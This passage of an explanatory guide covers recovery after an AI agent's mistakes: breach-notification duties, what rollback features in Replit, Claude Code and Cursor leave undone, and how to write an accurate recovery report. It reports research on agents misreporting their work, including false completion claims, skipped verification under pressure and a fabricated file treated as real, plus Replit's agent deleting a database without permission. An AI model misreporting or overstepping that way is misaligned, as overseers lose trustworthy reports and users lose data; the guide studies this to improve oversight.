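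Now suppose there is no access log. The company had sent the link to 3,000 customers by 10:19 and published it on its blog. If only one customer in 500 clicked within those minutes, six people saw the list. The company cannot show that a risk is unlikely, so it should notify the regulator, even though it is possible that nobody opened the file.

The table compares the likely result under each law. The HIPAA row assumes that the company is a clinic and the 480 people are its patients.

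| Law | Log shows no outside visit | Log shows 14 visits | No log |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, regulator | Record only | Notify | Notify |
| GDPR, the 480 people | No notice | Notify if the risk is high | Notify if the risk is high |
| Australia | No notice | Notify if serious harm is likely | Assess within 30 days, then notify if serious harm is likely |
| HIPAA | Probably no notice | Notify | Notify |
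| New York | No notice | No notice | No notice |

A missing log matters most where the company has to prove that the data is safe, as under HIPAA. It matters less in Australia, where exposing ordinary names and addresses may not be likely to cause serious harm, no matter who has seen them. In New York it makes no difference, because the list contains no private information as the state defines it, though it would if the agent had added a column of social security numbers.

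## Why do rollback features and agents' own reports make recovery look more complete than it is?

After the 10:00 restore, everything on the operator's screen suggests that the mistake is gone. An operator who believes this has no reason to open the link in the emails and may learn about the exposed spreadsheet only when a customer complains.

### What the restore screen covers

Replit promises that users can "confidently experiment" and compares its checkpoints to save points in a video game. Loading a saved game restores the whole game world, but a rollback doesn't undo an agent's effects on other people and companies. Replit's rollback instructions end with a check that the files, the database and the agent's context match the checkpoint, all of which the rollback itself can restore. The closest the page comes to a warning about outside effects is a later line advising users to consider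 the impact on "external integrations".

If a restore in Claude Code skips files because they are only links to files stored elsewhere, the user sees the message "Restored the code, but skipped N files". To find out which files, the user has to turn on debug logging before the restore. The number covers only files that the software was tracking, so it leaves out files the agent deleted with shell commands, as well as side effects such as sent emails. A restore without a warning may therefore still leave a lot unrepaired. If the agent did all its work through shell commands, the menu doesn't offer to restore code at all, which a user could easily take to mean that nothing changed.

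Restoring the conversation in Claude Code also puts the user's original prompt back in the input field, ready to edit or send again. If that prompt tells the agent to pay a supplier, as in the example run, pressing Enter could start a second payment.

A restore can itself be irreversible. In August 2025 a Cursor user reported in *'Restore Checkpoint' permanently destroys change history* that the pop-up read "you can always undo this later", but that the discarded changes could not be recovered. This is one bug report about one version. According to a reply in the forum thread *Restore Checkpoint not an option*, Cursor shows no restore button for cloud agents because their changes happen on a remote machine. This is inconvenient, but it avoids giving users false confidence.

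Neither Replit's nor Anthropic's checkpoint documentation describes a list of the emails, pushes and payments that the agent has made since the checkpoint. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a log of every action, with an undo button beside each reversible one and a clear message where undo is impossible. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that software should describe an undo by its consequences, because "Reverting a local file does not retract a release." For the example run, the restore screen could read:

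> This restores the project files and the conversation to 10:00. It does not undo 1 push, 3,200 emails, 1 blog post or 1 payment. These actions may have started others.

The last sentence covers effects such as the published package. A better screen would not make more actions reversible. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) points out that an operation can be undone only if its designers made it keep what is needed to reverse it.

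### Why an agent reports success when it has failed

After a rollback, the agent is a poor source on what it did. If the operator asked whether it had sent any emails, the agent would find none in its restored history and would probably answer no.

Agents also get this wrong with their history intact. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break agents that had their own email accounts. One researcher emailed a made-up password to an agent called Ash and later asked it to delete the message. Ash had no tool for deleting email, so with her approval it reset its local email setup and reported that the secret was gone. Ash's owner then found the message still in the mailbox on the email provider's website. The reset had affected only Ash's own machine, and it had cut off Ash's access to the mailbox, the one place to check. The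 study was a search for weaknesses, so it shows that such failures happen but not how often.

An agent may also take a tool's reply as proof of more than it shows. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that passed 225 tests, pushed its work and reported "Done". The push had succeeded but had gone to the wrong repository, so the pull request the user wanted to update had not changed. Another agent reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy" based on a health check of the previous version.

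Agents often claim to have finished a task without checking the result. In *RUIBench* (2026), which tested coding agents on robot tasks, Claude Code made 70 per cent of its false claims of completion without another observation, and OpenAI's Codex made 92 per cent. A fresh model that saw only the final camera images the agents had received recognised 70 per cent of Claude Code's false claims and 81 per cent of Codex's, so the agents usually already had evidence that the task had failed. Telling the agents when an individual action had failed helped only a little, because every action can succeed while the task as a whole fails.

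Pressure can make agents' reports less reliable. One test in *DecepEval* (2026), a benchmark of deception by agents, involved revoking a credential. The security procedure required independent verification before the agent could mark the job complete, but the prompt urged it to proceed and report success. The agent did so without the verification. An operator in a hurry after a leak might easily write such a prompt.

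### How often it happens

Several research groups have compared agents' claims with independent evidence. Yang and colleagues sampled 435 reports from real coding sessions and checked each against the record of the agent's actions. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to review sets of files and checked which files each one had opened (*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*). The tasks were feasible and the prompts put no pressure on the agents. When an agent had not opened every file, the researchers counted its report as misleading if it claimed a complete review or failed to mention the unopened files.

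Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, compared agents' closing claims with the final database state in simulated customer service and a set of personal apps. *AgentSWE* (2026) had coding agents modify other agents, then checked the modified agents' claims against effect logs, stored state and output files.

| Study | Task | False or misleading, all runs | False or misleading, failed or incomplete runs |
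|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Real coding sessions | 37% | Not measured |
| Smyth and colleagues | Reviewing files | 55% | 80% |
| Advani | Customer service | 6% | 36% |
| Advani | Personal apps | Not measured | 76% of those that stated an outcome |
| *RUIBench* | Robot tasks | Not measured | 82% (Claude Code), 71% (Codex) |
| *AgentSWE* | Modified agents | 39% (13 of 33) | Not measured |

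In customer service, only 6 per cent of all runs ended in a false claim, because most runs succeeded. The last column is more relevant to an operator who has just rolled back an agent, since that run has already gone wrong.

The numbers are not typical of all agents. Smyth and colleagues chose demanding tasks because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. The personal-app figure comes from older models such as GPT-4o. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* that Claude models wrote about 95 per cent of the responses in the collection that Yang and colleagues sampled. Still, all the studies found the problem, even though they used different tasks and kinds of evidence.

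The file-review result is the most worrying for recovery, because reconciliation also means reading long lists and noticing what does not belong. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58 per cent of the planted defects, while agents that had opened every file missed 32 per cent. Smyth and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that training may reward reports that look complete and that claiming to have finished a tedious job takes less effort than finishing it.

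In Advani's data, false claims made up 3 per cent of failures in telecom support, against 45 per cent for airlines and 48 per cent for retail. The simulated telecom customer could check the state of the system independently, which may have made the agents' claims more accurate. Only one setting had such a customer, so other differences could also explain the gap.

### Can a second model check the report?

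Asking the same agent how sure it is does not help much. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), Google's Gemini succeeded in 22 per cent of its tasks but estimated afterwards that it had succeeded in 77 per cent. Agents gave better estimates when asked to look for bugs in the work, but they were still overconfident.

A separate model finds more of the unfaithful claims in agents' reports when it is told which errors to look for. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra each report with the record of the run and simply asked it to find unfaithful claims. It found 60 per cent of them. With instructions based on errors the researchers had already catalogued, it found 87 per cent, with fewer false alarms. The older models Advani used as judges did much worse because confident language misled them. When each method could flag a tenth of the customer-service runs, the best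 judge caught 13 per cent of the false claims. A simple classifier based on word patterns caught 72 per cent, though half of the runs it flagged contained no false claim.

All these checkers work from the record of the run, so they can miss anything that isn't in it. Ash's record would have shown a completed reset, but someone would have had to check the mailbox to know whether the email was still there.

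### The Replit database

An agent can also be too pessimistic about recovery. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the entrepreneur community SaaStr, reported that Replit's agent had deleted a database without permission. The agent told him the database could not be restored. According to IT Brew, Replit's checkpoints did reverse the loss, and company spokesperson Patrick Purvis said the agent had "hallucinated" the limitation.

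Ash said the email was gone, and Replit's agent said the data was lost. Both were wrong, and neither had checked adequately. A false claim that data is lost is usually the easier error to correct, because the user can try restoring the data. But a user who believes the agent might start rebuilding the data by hand or let the backup expire.

Replit responded by making the agent search the company's documentation before it answers. This should help with questions about what the product can do, but the agent can't learn from the documentation whether a particular database has a usable checkpoint, because that depends on the database's state.

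### Does an undo button make people check less?

Users can reasonably check less of an agent's work in advance if they can reverse it, but they may also become less careful about actions that the undo button does not cover. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) argues that readily available rollbacks could weaken users' incentive to monitor their agents and developers' incentive to build good oversight, leaving whoever runs the rollback system to bear the consequences of failures. Researchers do not yet seem to have tested whether an undo option makes people approve more of an agent's actions or read them less carefully.

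The nearest evidence comes from tests of the agents themselves, and people may react differently. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) tested whether agents would act on incomplete information, and repeated some of the tests with a reversible action in place of an irreversible one. In one set of tests, 4 of 13 agents acted more often when the action was reversible, by 21 to 44 percentage points. In another, 3 did, by 29 to 38 points. Most of the agents showed no such rise. In a third set, 11 of the 12 agents that acted told the user in at most half of the runs in which they acted.

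*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners grant permissions to agents, suggests considering reversibility when deciding what to permit. This would let people focus on the actions that matter most, but it requires accurate labels of how reversible each action is. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) sorted 536 tools that agents can call into five classes, from no lasting change to irreversible. By default, their software asks the user about the three classes that are hardest to undo and leaves the other two to the existing permission settings.

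Sufi then reviewed 148 of the labels with an AI assistant. He rated 67 tools as harder to undo than their labels indicated and only 6 as easier. The review is weak evidence of the error rate because he was the only reviewer and is also an author. But nearly all the disagreements went in the same direction, and a label that makes an action look easier to undo than it is removes the question that might have stopped a mistake.

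### What snapshots do prevent

Snapshots are still worth using despite these problems, but they should be described accurately. Tang and colleagues analysed 20,574 coding sessions and found 16,118 cases in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. In 90.5 per cent of these cases, the agent's action wasted effort and reduced trust but did no irreversible damage to a system. The figure is rough because the model that rated severity agreed with the human raters only 64 per cent of the time, and the data exclude damage that no developer noticed. Even so, it suggests that a saved copy or some extra work can repair most mistakes by coding agents.

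Restoring a snapshot can also erase work done after it was taken. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, let someone else change it afterwards, and then restored the saved copy. The file looked just as it had before the agent's edit, but the other person's changes were gone. A merge, which removes only the agent's edit, kept the later changes if they were in a different paragraph and left overlapping ones for a person to resolve. In a database, deleting a table an agent had created also deleted a row someone had added since.

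### An accurate recovery report

A recovery report should state what is true outside the recovery boundary as well as inside it. Five headings cover the possibilities. *Compensated* and *contained* mean the same as before, and the other three work as follows:

- *Restored* means that the earlier state is back and nothing of the change remains. Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for this: a full record of the earlier state, the authority to write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider who has seen or acted on the change.
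- *Outstanding* means that the effect is known and someone still has to deal with it.
- *Unknown* means that nobody has established what happened.

Suppose it is 11:00 in the example run. The operator has sent the correction, a stranger has used the cloud key, and the spreadsheet's log shows 14 visits from people the company cannot identify. The report should begin with a line above the headings, so that nobody tries to reverse the payment: "The payment of $4,800 for invoice 2207 was correct and stands." The rest could look like this.

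| Heading | Entry | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Restored | Project files and sandbox programs, as of 10:00 | A comparison with the checkpoint, and a check for colleagues' later work |
| Compensated | Wrong price in 3,200 emails | Delivery records for the correction, matched against the original recipients |
| Compensated | Wrong price on the blog | The corrected page, as a visitor sees it |
| Contained | Cloud key, revoked at 10:16 | A test request with the old key, which AWS refuses |
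| Contained | The stranger's session and the user `support-2` | The rule that blocks older sessions, a user list without `support-2`, and no later requests from either |
| Contained | Spreadsheet, closed at 10:19 | The link, opened in a browser that is not signed in |
| Contained | Package version 2.4.1, withdrawn at 10:40 | A fresh install, which gets another version |
| Contained | The commit, removed from `main` | A fresh clone without it |
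| Outstanding | Invoices that the stranger downloaded | The log entry, the customers affected, and who decides whether to notify them |
| Outstanding | Notice to the data protection regulator | When the operator learned of the exposure, the deadline of 10:18 on Friday, and who will send it |
| Outstanding | Orders at $89 until 6 p.m. | A list of orders from the shop, updated after 6 p.m. |
| Unknown | Who the 14 visitors were and whether they kept copies | The access log, and a note of what it cannot show |
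| Unknown | Whether the stranger did anything else with the key | Which logs were switched on, and the time of the next check |

Evidence of recovery should come from the service that holds the state and be collected after the repair. It must also concern the right object. A health check of the previous version proves nothing about the new one, and an install on a computer with a stored copy of version 2.4.1 does not show what a new customer would get. *AgentSWE* notes that a completed entry in the effect log does not show that the resulting state is correct.

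An agent can draft the recovery report, but a script or a person should run the checks. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) describes agents that could not obtain a file, wrote one themselves, saved it under the requested name and then treated it as the original. The report should therefore link to each service's own record instead of the agent's copy.

Entries can change after 11:00. If the old session makes a new request at noon, its entry moves from contained back to outstanding. The company should give each action an identifier and keep the evidence, as *When Agents Act Unwatched* recommends, because the people affected may discover the harm much later. If one of the 480 people finds their address on another website in the spring, the company will need the access log to work out whether the address came from the spreadsheet.
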